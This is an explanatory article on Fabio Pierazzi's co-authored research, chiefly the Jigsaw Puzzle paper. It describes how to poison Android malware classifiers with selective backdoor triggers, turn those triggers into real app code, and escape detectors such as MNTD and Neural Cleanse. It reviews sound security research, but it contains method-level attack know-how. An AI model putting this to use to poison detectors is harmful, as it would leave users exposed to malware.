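# Fabio Pierazzi's work on backdoor and poisoning attacks against malware classifiers

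## How malware classifiers are trained and how their training data can be attacked

Fabio Pierazzi is an Associate Professor in Information Security at University College London. Pierazzi (2025) gives his field as "Trustworthy AI for Systems Security" on his Bluesky profile. An older King's College London staff page, *Dr Fabio Pierazzi*, lists him as a lecturer in computer science. Part of his research concerns malware classifiers, which are machine-learning models that label a program malicious or benign. These models learn from examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change what the models learn. Security researchers call this poisoning.

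Pierazzi co-wrote four publications relevant to this subject. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor for malware classifiers, a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a program contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Limin Yang of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign is the first of its eight authors and Pierazzi the sixth; the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Shae McFadden, whose doctorate Pierazzi supervises, then wrote a conference poster, *RPAL* (2023), and a workshop paper, *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* (2024), with Zeliang Kan, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Pierazzi. Both examine how far routine retraining repairs a poisoned classifier. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers assemble Android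 malware datasets. Pierazzi is the last of its seven authors.

*Trust Under Siege* (2025), a fifth paper on the same subject, showed that an outsider can make antivirus engines issue false labels. Its authors are Tianwei Lan, Luca Demetrio, Farid Nait-Abdesselam, Yufei Han and Simone Aonzo, not Pierazzi. Lan and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. The only connection to Pierazzi's work is that they cite *Jigsaw Puzzle* and the 2024 workshop paper.

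### From an app to a label

An Android app comes as a single package file containing the compiled code, images, text, and a manifest that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Researchers often get these files from AndroZoo, a repository that copies apps from Google Play and other markets. Chow and colleagues report that it holds more than 25.8 million apps. According to Yang and colleagues, antivirus companies also get files through the software on customers' machines, honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks), and open interfaces where anyone on the internet can submit a file for scanning.

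Security companies train malware classifiers on files from strangers mostly because they need so many. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) observe that training pipelines often rely on crowdsourced feeds. A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and Severi and colleagues see the harmless ones as a particular difficulty because they come in so many versions, custom builds and compiler variants. A company may add a small vetted collection of its own, but few can afford the specialists and tools needed to screen every incoming file.

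VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with many antivirus products, is the most important open interface in this literature. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the site uses over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services. Any user can submit a file from a browser or a script. By VirusTotal's account, the service began as an exchange in which the sender got a report and the antivirus companies got new malware samples. Anyone who uploads the torch app to have it scanned therefore also sends it to people who train detectors.

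Lan and colleagues explain that many of the engines use signatures. A signature is a fingerprint of a known malicious file or a stretch of bytes from one, and the engine flags new files that match. The engines' verdicts often differ, so dataset builders need a rule for turning some 70 verdicts into one label. The usual rule is a VirusTotal threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file before they label it malware.

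Yang and colleagues used a common labelling rule, which counts an app as benign if no antivirus engine flags it and malicious if four or more do. They discarded apps with one to three detections as "grayware". Applying the rule to a sample of AndroZoo apps from January 2015 to October 2016 left 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious apps. The engines' reports also include names for the malware they recognise, and a tool called Euphony reconciled these names into 400 malware families, which are groups of malicious programs with shared code or traits, often from one author.

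The threshold of four engines is a choice, and other datasets use higher ones. One well-known Android dataset that Chow and colleagues examined uses 15. In EMBER, a Windows dataset, at least 40 engines flagged each malicious file. Chow and colleagues also point out that the threshold affects which apps stay in the dataset, as well as how they are labeled. On AndroZoo, a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the apps that are not benign, leaving only the malware that several engines agree on.

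Human analysts cannot do this work instead. *DRMD*, another paper Pierazzi co-authored with McFadden, Foley and colleagues, notes that there are thousands of new apps a day and limited capacity to review them manually.

### From the label to a working classifier

A feature extractor first turns the torch app into numbers, and the classifier receives only those numbers. For Android, the standard scheme is Drebin, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. Each Drebin feature is 1 if the app has a particular property and 0 if it doesn't. The property might be that the app requests permission to send text messages, or that its code contains a particular call to the operating system or a particular network address. The original Drebin collection has more than 545,000 features in eight groups, four drawn from the manifest and four from the code.

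Nearly all of an app's feature values are zero. Yang and colleagues kept the 10,000 most useful features, and on average 50.2 of them were non-zero in a malicious app and 49.5 in a benign one. The classifier therefore has to identify malware by which features an app has rather than how many.

Researchers call the list of numbers the feature space and the real program behind it the problem space. The distinction matters for every attack on these models because changing a 0 to a 1 in the list is easy, but an attacker has to change the app so that the extractor produces that 1 and the app still runs.

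Training then fits a formula that reproduces the labels from the numbers. The original Drebin classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives each feature a weight and classifies an app by the sum of the weights of its ticked features. Yang and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which can also respond to combinations of features. In both cases, a feature that appears mostly in apps labelled benign will tend to push the classification towards benign, even if it has nothing to do with being harmless, and poisoning attacks exploit this.

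Most apps are harmless, which makes plain accuracy a poor yardstick. On the dataset just described, a model that called every app benign would be right 90% of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines how much malware the classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Suppose a test set holds 100 apps, 10 of them malicious, and the classifier raises 12 alarms, 8 of them correct. It has caught 8 of 10 malicious apps (a recall of 0.8), and 8 of its 12 alarms were right (a precision of about 0.67). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

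F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.67) / (0.8 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The same classifier is 94% accurate, but that figure considerably overstates how well it performs. The model that never raises an alarm has an F1 score of 0.

AUC ("area under the curve") suits detectors that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a random item of the kind the detector is looking for scores higher than a random item of the other kind. If a tool for spotting poisoned classifiers gives two poisoned ones scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.2, then three of the four poisoned-clean pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing.

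A trained classifier becomes less accurate as malware authors and ordinary developers change their programs, a problem known as concept drift. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on a year's worth of apps and saw its F1 score drop from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of new ones. Pierazzi leads a doctoral project on the causes of drift, UCL's *Drift Forensics of Machine Learning for Malware Classification*. The remedy is retraining, sometimes by active learning, in which the model selects a few new samples, typically those it classifies with the least confidence, and an analyst labels them. Each round of retraining adds new files from outside.

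### Where an outsider can get in

An outsider can attack this pipeline through its samples or its labels. The samples are easier to attack because the pipeline accepts files from strangers.

The labels look better protected. Severi and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot control them, because they come from several independent detection engines run by third parties. This argument is strong for malware mislabelled as benign, since under the rule used in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, malware gets a benign label only if no engine flags it. It is far weaker for harmless apps mislabelled as malicious. Four alarms from about 70 engines are enough to label a harmless app malicious, and a single alarm is enough to remove it from the dataset. Lan and colleagues exploited this weakness with label spoofing, in which the attacker alters a harmless program so that the engines flag it as malicious.

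The papers also differ on who the victim is. Yang and colleagues consider antivirus companies that retrain on files from the wild. Lan and colleagues target downstream users who treat the consensus of antivirus engines as ground truth, and explicitly do not assume that vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal uploads.

Attackers may want quite different things from a poisoned model. An availability attack, or denial of service, lowers its overall accuracy until nobody can use it. An integrity attack changes chosen decisions and leaves the rest alone. Lan and colleagues write both as one nested problem. Let *D*train be the defender's clean training data, *D* the attacker's contribution, and *f*\* the classifier that results from training on the two together. The attacker looks for

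the *D* that maximises the error of *f*\* on *D*test, where *f*\* minimises the error on *D*train ∪ *D*.

This is an availability attack if *D*test is the whole test set, and an integrity attack if it is a single program. The formula also shows that poisoning is hard because the attacker never modifies *f*\* directly and has to anticipate a training run that somebody else will carry out. Backdoors are integrity attacks, but they target any input that carries the trigger, including programs that do not exist yet. They are also harder to notice, because the F1 score on ordinary apps hardly changes.

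Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the samples' features but not their labels, so a benign file with a trigger added is still correctly labeled benign. Label flipping changes only the labels, while a dirty-label attack changes both features and labels. Lan and colleagues argue that label spoofing fits none of these categories because the attacker gets the engines to assign the wrong label instead of assigning it directly.

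Lan and colleagues list 15 earlier papers on poisoning malware classifiers. All seven clean-label attacks on the list, including *Jigsaw Puzzle*, are meant to change specific decisions that the attacker chooses. The only two attacks that flip labels, one of them from the 2024 paper by McFadden and colleagues, are meant to lower overall accuracy.

### The backdoor of Severi and colleagues

*Jigsaw Puzzle* builds on an earlier clean-label attack, which Giorgio Severi, Jim Meyer, Scott Coull and Alina Oprea presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. They had to work out which few of the thousands of available features the poisoned files should carry as the trigger.

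Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's decisions, to find influential features. For each program, SHAP splits the model's output into one contribution per feature. A positive contribution pushes the output towards "malicious", a negative one pushes it towards "benign", and one near zero has little effect. The attacker adds up a feature's contributions over all the programs in a dataset to see how strongly it influences the model, and in which direction.

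They tried two ways of using these scores. The first selects the features with the most influence, regardless of direction, and gives them values that are rare or that favour neither class. Few real programs fall in that region of the feature space, so a modest number of poisoned files can shift the classifier's decision boundary there. The drawback is that the poisoned files resemble nothing else in the data.

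The other method is stealthier because the finished trigger is a combination of values that already occurs in real software. The attacker takes the feature that most strongly indicates a benign program, gives it a value common in benign programs, and discards every program without that value. The attacker then repeats the search among the remaining programs until the trigger is large enough. On Windows files, triggers of up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands of real programs, while those built with the first method matched none after three or four features.

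The attacker needs to put the trigger only into harmless files, which antivirus engines correctly label benign when they are submitted. A company trains its model on these files, and the model comes to associate the trigger with harmless software. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware. To check that the labels would stay the same, Severi and colleagues ran altered Windows programs in a sandbox and scanned them with two commercial antivirus engines. No harmless file lost its benign label, but the altered malware kept its malicious behaviour in only 61–66% of cases.

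The attack's success depends heavily on which features the attacker can change. On EMBER, when the attacker could change any of the 2,351 features, a trigger of eight features and a poisoning rate of 1% (6,000 files) left one classifier recognising less than 3% of the triggered malware that it had caught before. But most EMBER features are hashed summaries that an attacker cannot set to chosen values by editing a program. Severi and colleagues' tool could set only 17 features in a real file, and with those the attack needed a poisoning rate of 2% to do comparable damage. On the Drebin data, they only added features, from two of the eight groups. With a 30-feature trigger and 2% poisoning, the classifier still recognised 42.9% of the triggered malware, so about 57% passed as benign (the attack success rate). Accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03%. The attacker must also know which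 features the victim's model uses, which Severi and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

Their backdoor is universal, so it benefits any malware that carries the trigger, whoever wrote it. Yang and colleagues saw little reason for a malware author to help other authors' malware, and the breadth of the effect also leaves traces in the model that a newer detection method can find. They designed a selective backdoor that is meant to protect only the attacker's own malware family.

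## How the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor protects one malware family

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who writes one family of Android malware and wants to protect only that family. The attacker can submit benign apps that an antivirus company may later use for retraining, but has no access to the training process and cannot change the labels.

The attacker wants the retrained classifier to classify malware from the attacker's own family as benign when it carries the trigger. The classifier should still classify other families' malware as malicious and benign apps as benign, even when they carry the trigger. Apps without the trigger should be classified as before.

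The hard part is getting the classifier to let one family's malware through while still stopping other families' malware that carries the same trigger. Because the trigger is the same, the difference must come from what the apps already contained. Members of a family tend to have traits in common. In all ten families that Yang and colleagues measured, two apps from the same family were on average closer together in the feature space than apps from different families, though the gap varied. For Mobisec the distances were 4.65 and 7.26, and for Youmi only 7.95 and 8.19. The attacker searches for a trigger that complements a family's common traits, as one piece of a jigsaw fits another. The search works directly from samples of the family, so the attacker doesn't have to specify those traits.

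As in the attack of Severi and colleagues, the attacker adds the trigger only to benign apps, so whether the backdoor is selective depends on which features make up the trigger. These features must make the classifier label malware from the attacker's family as benign without doing the same for other families.

### Computing the trigger

Yang and colleagues write the trigger as a list *m* with one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature belongs to the trigger and 0 if it does not. An app with features *x* then becomes

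x\* = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose a classifier uses only five features and a torch app has the first and the fourth, so x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). A trigger consisting of the second and fourth features is m = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Then 1 − m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), its product with x is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and adding m gives x\* = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The app has gained the second feature, already had the fourth and lost nothing. The formula only ever adds features, which suits software because deleting code can break an app.

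To choose *m*, the attacker minimises a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from what the attacker wants:

λ₁l₁ + λ₂l₂ + λ₃l₃ + λ₄‖m‖₁

The terms l₁, l₂ and l₃ measure the classifier's error on apps that carry the trigger. The desired label is "benign" for malware from the target family (l₁), "malicious" for other malware (l₂), and "benign" for benign apps (l₃). Each error is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the desired label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The last term, ‖m‖₁, counts the features in the trigger, so minimizing it keeps the trigger small.

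Yang and colleagues set λ₁ to 5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, because they would accept some accidental protection of other malware in order to protect the target reliably. They started λ₄ at 0.001.

The attacker has to measure these errors on a poisoned classifier, but making one requires a trigger, and choosing a trigger requires a poisoned classifier to test it on. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model locally and improves the trigger and the model in turn. Starting from a random trigger, the attacker adjusts it at each step to lower the loss on the current model, rounds its entries to 0 or 1, and adds it to a fixed set of benign apps. The attacker then trains the model a little further on those apps together with clean ones, which keep it accurate on ordinary software. When the search ends, the attacker discards the model and submits the benign apps with the final trigger. Yang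 and colleagues report in their supplement that the search took up to two hours per family on one server.

The attack needs few poisoned apps. Yang and colleagues trained the victim's classifier on about 100,200 apps (67% of their 149,534) and poisoned 0.1% of them, or about 100 benign apps. When they ran the universal backdoor of Severi and colleagues on the same data at that rate, only 34% of the triggered malware passed as benign. That backdoor needed a poisoning rate of 4% and a trigger of 80 features to reach 89%. A company's training set can be much larger than a research dataset, however, and an attacker would have to poison 10,000 apps to reach 0.1% of ten million.

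### Results on ten families

Yang and colleagues first tested the attack in the feature space, where they edited lists of numbers instead of real apps. They gave the attacker all the training data and a local model of the same design as the victim's. The success rates below are averages over five training runs and include only malware that a clean classifier would have caught.

| Family | Apps | Features in trigger | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
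|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 20 | 0.977 | 0.183 |
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 0.979 | 0.234 |
| Adwo | 60 | 34 | 0.810 | 0.282 |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 0.800 | 0.476 |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 0.916 | 0.663 |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 0.954 | 0.500 |
| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 0.959 | 0.140 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 0.927 | 0.087 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 0.742 | 0.123 |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 27 | 0.968 | 0.412 |

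The trigger rarely caused false alarms, and at most 0.09% of triggered benign apps were classified as malicious. A clean classifier had an F1 score of 0.926. The poisoned classifiers scored between 0.923 and 0.928 on ordinary apps for nine families and 0.912 for Kuguo, a small exception to the paper's statement that the score always stayed above 0.92.

Yang and colleagues describe the ten families as a random selection. They used the same description in their February 2022 preprint, but that list included Revmob instead of Kuguo. The success rates for Revmob were 0.860 on the family and 0.618 on other malware. The results for the other nine families are identical in both versions. In the published version, they moved Revmob to an appendix on the 13 largest families, which make up 80% of the malware. They judge the attack reasonably successful on eight of those 13. One of the failures is Dowgin,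 the second-largest family, whose trigger also protected 85% of other malware.

Airpush had the lowest attack success rate of the ten families. The Airpush apps that the poisoned classifier still detected usually had many malicious features, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a small trigger could not outweigh them. Doubling λ₁ and λ₂ raised the success rate from 0.742 to 0.908, but the success rate on other malware also rose, from 0.123 to 0.423.

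For Cussul and Tencentprotect, the trigger protected the family well but also protected at least half of the malware from other families. Yang and colleagues found that features common in these two families are also common in other malware, possibly because malware authors reuse each other's code. As a check, they used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to separate each family from other malware. Its error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, compared with 0.0006 for Mobisec and 0.0010 for Leadbolt.

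So similarity among a family's apps isn't enough for the attack to work well. Cussul's apps were more alike than those of any other family in the table, but much of what they shared was not distinctive. Family size doesn't explain the weak results either, since the attack worked well on Kuguo, the largest family.

### When the attacker knows less

A real attacker would not have the victim's full training data or know the design of its model. Yang and colleagues tested the attack under these limits on Mobisec and Leadbolt, where it had worked well, and on Tencentprotect, where it had been less selective.

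With a random 10% of the training data, which covered about 98 of the 400 families, the attacker still had a success rate of 0.950 for Mobisec and 0.750 for Leadbolt, but the rate for Tencentprotect fell to 0.494. With 20% of the data, the rates were 0.929, 0.777 and 0.906, respectively.

The attack still worked when the attacker's neural network differed in size from the victim's. The victim's network had 1,024 hidden units, and Yang and colleagues computed triggers on networks with 32 and 2,048. The success rate was at least 90% in every case, although the Leadbolt trigger from the 32-unit network also protected 66% of other malware.

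Getting the type of model wrong reduced the attack's success much more. When the victim used a support vector machine (SVM), triggers computed on a neural network had success rates of 0.922 for Mobisec, 0.202 for Leadbolt and 0.126 for Tencentprotect. Increasing the poisoning rate to 0.5% raised all three success rates to at least 0.755, but the triggers then also protected about half of other malware.

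This result is easy to explain if that SVM was linear, like the original Drebin classifier. In a linear model, adding a feature shifts the score by the same amount in every app that lacked it, so the model cannot respond to a combination of trigger and family traits. The attack's success then depends mostly on how far a family lies from the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues did find that Leadbolt lies further from the SVM's boundary than Mobisec.

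They also tested the two handicaps together. With 10% of the data, an SVM as the victim and 0.5% poisoning, the attack worked for Mobisec (0.980) and Tencentprotect (0.944) but not for Leadbolt (0.314).

The defender may already know the family from older variants. To test this case, Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the target family's samples to the victim's training data, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malicious. The attack's success rates were 0.996 for Mobisec, 0.881 for Leadbolt and 0.885 for Tencentprotect. Knowing the family therefore gave the defender little protection against samples that carried the trigger, at least when the attacker had the right type of model.

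### From a list of features to a real app

All these results concern lists of numbers, but an attacker needs apps that produce those numbers. For this step, Yang and colleagues used a framework from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which sets out the conditions an attack on real programs must satisfy. That paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020, is about evasion, in which the attacker disguises malware from a classifier that has already been trained.

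They ask anyone designing such an attack to specify four things:

- the changes available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it
- the behaviour that the program must keep
- what makes the changed program plausible to a human who inspects it
- the cleaning steps that the changes must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs

In the journal version, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) with Pierazzi among the authors, "absent artifacts" takes the place of the last item.

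An attacker can't turn a list of numbers back into an app, so they have to change the app itself, see which features result, and accept some unintended ones. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Their attack transplanted pieces of benign apps into malware and evaded both Drebin and a hardened version of it, with a few minutes of computation per app.

Yang and colleagues extended that tool, which could extract code for only two kinds of feature, to cover every kind in their feature space. For each feature in the trigger, the tool searches benign apps for working code that produces it and picks the fragment with the fewest side effects. It takes code only from benign apps to avoid accidentally changing a poisoned app's label. The added code is placed inside a condition that is never true, so it never runs, but automated analysis has trouble establishing this.

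Collecting the fragments took 144 hours and covered 2,171 of the 10,000 features. An attacker can then reuse the collection for any family and build a trigger in minutes. The fragments also bring in features the attacker didn't choose, and these side effects can make up most of the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' example for Mobisec, the trigger had 31 features, of which they had chosen seven.

The attack still worked in real code on the three families examined most closely. Its success rates on the target family were 0.925 for Mobisec, 0.791 for Leadbolt and 0.920 for Tencentprotect, compared with 0.133, 0.041 and 0.418 on other malware. The triggers grew for Mobisec and Tencentprotect, but Leadbolt's shrank from 18 features to 6 because the tool had no code for some of the original ones. The preprint gives the smaller trigger as the likely reason for Leadbolt's lower success rate.

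The results across all ten families are less favourable. Yang and colleagues count the backdoor as selective for six of them, including Cussul, whose trigger also protected 63% of other malware. For the other four, side effects made the backdoor nearly universal. Success on other malware rose from 0.123 to 0.992 for Airpush, from 0.412 to 0.919 for Kuguo, from 0.282 to 0.908 for Adwo and from 0.476 to 0.875 for Youmi.

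Making the search penalise features with many side effects partly fixed this. It lowered the figure for other malware to 0.593 for Adwo and 0.548 for Youmi, but success on the families themselves also dropped, to 0.870 and 0.732.

Using real code also made the attack harder for an attacker with little knowledge. Against an SVM, access to 10% of the training data was no longer enough. With 30%, the triggers protected all three target families, but the triggers for Mobisec and Tencentprotect also protected more than 80% of other malware.

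### Whether the modified apps work

Yang and colleagues write only one sentence about whether the changed apps run, saying they verified this "by running the malware in Android emulators". They do not say how many apps they ran or what they checked. The preprint's description of the same step does not mention this test.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2020 tool in *DroidBreaker* and found serious faults. When they ran the original code, it built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against the hardened version. The condition that hides the added code conflicted with the software that inserts it. After they fixed that, all 100 apps built and installed, but none of the 50 they tested would run, because the tool had added malformed classes that Android rejects at start-up.

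A second fix got all 50 running. Scano and colleagues then compared each app's calls to the Android system with those of the unmodified original. They report 32 matches in a table but 38 in the text. An app can therefore start without crashing and still have lost some of its original behaviour, so launching it in an emulator is weak evidence that the malware still works.

They also found that the tool undercounts side effects. It accounted for 5.0 features per app on average against Drebin, while the finished apps had 20.7 changed features. The difference came from supporting code that FlowDroid, the program-analysis library behind the tool, added along with the fragments.

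Scano and colleagues tested the 2020 code, not the extended version in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, so their figures do not apply directly to it. Some of the problems they found may also come from the tool's age, since it depended heavily on the versions of the Android software around it. But *Jigsaw Puzzle* relies on FlowDroid too. If its triggers also have uncounted side effects, its selectivity results on real code are probably too optimistic, since the side effects it did count were enough to ruin selectivity for four families out of ten.

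A crash would matter less for the 100 poisoned apps than for the malware the attacker releases afterwards, which has to work. A Drebin-style extractor reads an app's files without running it, so a broken benign app could still poison the training data.

Such attacks may still be possible despite the faults. Scano and colleagues wrote a replacement that makes smaller changes, and 46 of the 50 apps they tested kept their behaviour. They also dispute part of the 2020 framework, arguing that an attack need not look plausible to a human if it only has to fool a classifier. They point out that nobody had asked analysts whether transplanted code looks natural.

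### Old apps and a random split

Yang and colleagues used apps from 2015 and 2016 in their main experiments because family names were readily available for that period. Most of these experiments attacked a neural network with one hidden layer, and the only other type of model they attacked was an SVM. Their only test outside Android used Windows programs and a larger network, but no real code. They report in the supplement that the triggers in this test protected between 77% and 100% of the target family, but also between 31% and 97% of other malware.

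Yang and colleagues also divided their apps between training and testing at random, so the classifier could learn from apps newer than those in its test. *TESSERACT* (2019), an earlier study of experimental bias in malware classification with Pierazzi as second author, argues against this and calls for training on older apps and testing on newer ones. Feargus Pendlebury and Lorenzo Cavallaro also worked on both papers. Yang and colleagues say they avoided a split by time because they wanted to measure the backdoor "without the effect of goodware/malware evolution".

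That is a reasonable way to isolate the backdoor's effect, but an attacker cannot avoid that evolution, because the poisoned apps have to enter the training data before the malware that benefits from them appears. An appendix to the paper gives some idea of how this affects the attack. Yang and colleagues tested the classifiers they had poisoned with 2015–2016 data on variants from 2017 to 2020, which they could find for eight of the ten families. They counted only variants that the classifier still caught without the trigger.

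The success rate was lower than in the main test for seven of the eight families. It fell from 0.979 to 0.878 for Mobisec, from 0.977 to 0.658 for Plankton and from 0.810 to 0.478 for Adwo, but rose from 0.742 to 0.893 for Airpush. Many triggers evidently keep working on malware written years later. However, the researchers did not retrain the classifiers in the meantime, whereas a company would, and they give no figures for how much other malware from those years the triggers protected.

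## Whether defences can find or remove the backdoor

An antivirus company could look for a backdoor in its training data, in the finished classifier, or in the new apps the classifier labels. Yang and colleagues tried four published detectors that together cover all three places. They found none made for malware classifiers, so they adapted general ones, most of them designed for images and for models with many possible labels.

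STRIP checks a new app by adding its features to those of 100 random clean apps, one at a time, and running each mixture through the classifier. Predictions should vary for an ordinary app, whereas a strong trigger should make nearly every mixture come out as benign. STRIP therefore treats unusually consistent predictions as a sign of a trigger.

Activation Clustering looks for poisoned apps in the training data. It records how each app activates the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, then uses these activations to divide the apps with the same label into two groups. Poisoned apps should form a small group of their own, because the network responds to the trigger as well as to their ordinary features.

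Neural Cleanse checks the classifier by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that gives every input that label. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one label, so the change needed for that label should be unusually small.

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) also checks the classifier, but without searching for the trigger. The defender trains many "shadow models", some clean and some poisoned with random triggers, and runs the same test inputs through all of them. Another model learns to tell from the outputs which shadow models are poisoned, and the defender then applies it to the suspect classifier. An optional step, query tuning, adjusts the test inputs during this training to make clean and poisoned models easier to tell apart.

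### What the detectors found

Yang and colleagues first built a simple universal backdoor to check that the detectors could work on Android data. Its trigger was the 10 to 20 features that most strongly indicated a benign app, and 99.98% of malware carrying the trigger passed as benign. They then tested Jigsaw Puzzle backdoors for Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect.

STRIP had an AUC of 0.801 on the universal backdoor and between 0.396 and 0.486 on Jigsaw Puzzle. When set to reject 3% of clean apps, it still missed 97% of apps with the universal trigger. When set to reject 15%, it missed about a third of apps with the universal trigger and 88–90% of those with a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger.

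The choice of test apps partly explains the drop. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 triggered apps, both benign and malicious, but the three families have only 48, 210 and 142 apps. Most of the triggered apps must therefore have come from outside the target family, where the backdoor is not supposed to work. A fairer test would measure how often STRIP catches triggered malware from the target family.

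Yang and colleagues report in their supplement that Activation Clustering could not distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. The method splits the apps under each label into two groups and flags the label as poisoned if the smaller group holds less than 35% of them. It flagged the malware label in every model, although the attacker had poisoned no malware. It flagged the benign label in two of the three poisoned models and two of the three clean ones. Only about 0.1% of the benign apps were poisoned, but the smaller groups held 26% to 44% of all benign apps, so these groups must mostly reflect ordinary differences between apps.

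Neural Cleanse normally compares many labels and looks for an outlier, which is impossible with only two labels. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models instead. To make malware look benign, Neural Cleanse needed 21 features in the clean models and 28, 20 and 22 in the poisoned ones. So even a clean classifier has combinations of about 20 features that make almost any malware look benign, at least in the feature space. A search for small universal triggers will find these whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

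Of the defences, MNTD did best. In the main Android test, Yang and colleagues trained it on 2,304 clean and 2,304 poisoned shadow models, then used it to try to tell 256 clean classifiers from 256 poisoned ones. The table gives its results with query tuning.

| Backdoor | Poisoning rate | Features MNTD used for its random triggers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, Windows | 4% | the 35 that can be edited | 0.919 |
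| Severi and colleagues, Android | 4% | 309 from the two groups the attack uses | 0.862 |
| Simple universal backdoor, Android | not given | top benign features | 0.960 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, feature space | 0.1–0.2% | all 10,000 | 0.518–0.545 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, real code | 0.1–0.2% | all 10,000 | 0.514–0.524 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, real code | 0.1–0.2% | the exact 2,171 the attacker could use | 0.476–0.515 |

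Without query tuning, MNTD's highest AUC on Jigsaw Puzzle was 0.557 in the feature space and 0.566 in real code. MNTD did no better when given the exact list of features for which the attacker had code. Yang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a defender to have this list, since it depends on which benign apps the attacker took code from.

### Does selectivity explain the stealth?

Yang and colleagues give selectivity as the first reason for these results. Most detectors assume that a trigger works on a whole class of inputs, and a backdoor for one family should leave a smaller footprint in the model. Yang and colleagues also mention other reasons, such as a two-label classifier giving a detector less information than one with many labels. Their tests cannot separate these explanations because the universal and selective backdoors in the table also differ in other ways.

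MNTD started with more information about some backdoors than others. For the simple universal backdoor, it drew its random triggers from the same ranking of benign features that the attacker used. For the backdoor of Severi and colleagues, it drew them from the few features that the attacker could change. For Jigsaw Puzzle, it drew them from all 10,000 features. Yang and colleagues explain in the preprint that they widened the choice because MNTD did poorly on Jigsaw Puzzle when limited to the top benign features.

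That was reasonable, since Jigsaw Puzzle triggers can include other features, but it made the shadow models match the real attack less closely. The test with the exact list only partly corrects this, because a list of 2,171 features is still seven times as long as one of 309, and random triggers from it are not optimised to protect one family.

Yang and colleagues also used far more poisoned apps to test the Android version of Severi and colleagues' backdoor (about 4,000) than to test Jigsaw Puzzle (100 to 200). They chose the higher poisoning rate to give the two attacks similar success rates, and they regard Jigsaw Puzzle's low rate as a benefit of its selectivity. The comparison is fair for an attacker choosing between the two, but it doesn't show whether MNTD missed Jigsaw Puzzle because the backdoor was selective or because the smaller number of poisoned apps changed the model less.

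Some results suggest that a backdoor can escape MNTD without being very selective. MNTD missed the Cussul backdoor, which protected 66% of other malware. It also missed backdoors with real-code triggers from an attacker who had 30% of the data and the wrong type of model, even though two of the three triggers protected more than 80% of other malware.

The AUCs in that last test were far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, at 0.117 for Mobisec, 0.097 for Leadbolt and 0.002 for Tencentprotect. An AUC of 0.002 means that MNTD almost always gave the clean model a higher score than the poisoned one, so its scores did separate the two, but in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the shadow models and the tested ones, and argue that reversing the scores would spoil the results on clean models. A defender who trained MNTD on backdoors of this kind might still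 be able to use the difference, provided it comes from the poisoning and not from some other feature of how the models were trained.

More selective triggers were harder for MNTD to detect in one setting, where the attacker worked in the feature space with 10% of the data and the wrong type of model. MNTD's AUC was 0.660 for Tencentprotect, whose trigger protected 56% of other malware, but 0.457 for Mobisec and 0.551 for Leadbolt, whose triggers were more selective.

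A like-for-like comparison would vary only how much other malware the trigger protects, and keep the classifier, poisoning rate, trigger size and information given to MNTD in advance the same. Yang and colleagues already had a useful backdoor for this. Their real-code trigger for Airpush had 80 features, as many as the trigger they used for Severi and colleagues' attack, and it protected 99% of other malware at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. If MNTD detected this backdoor, selectivity probably hides the others, but if MNTD missed it, the low poisoning rate would be a better explanation. But for triggers in real code, they ran MNTD on only three families, partly because it is slow to train and needs separate training for each one.

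### Ideas for new defences

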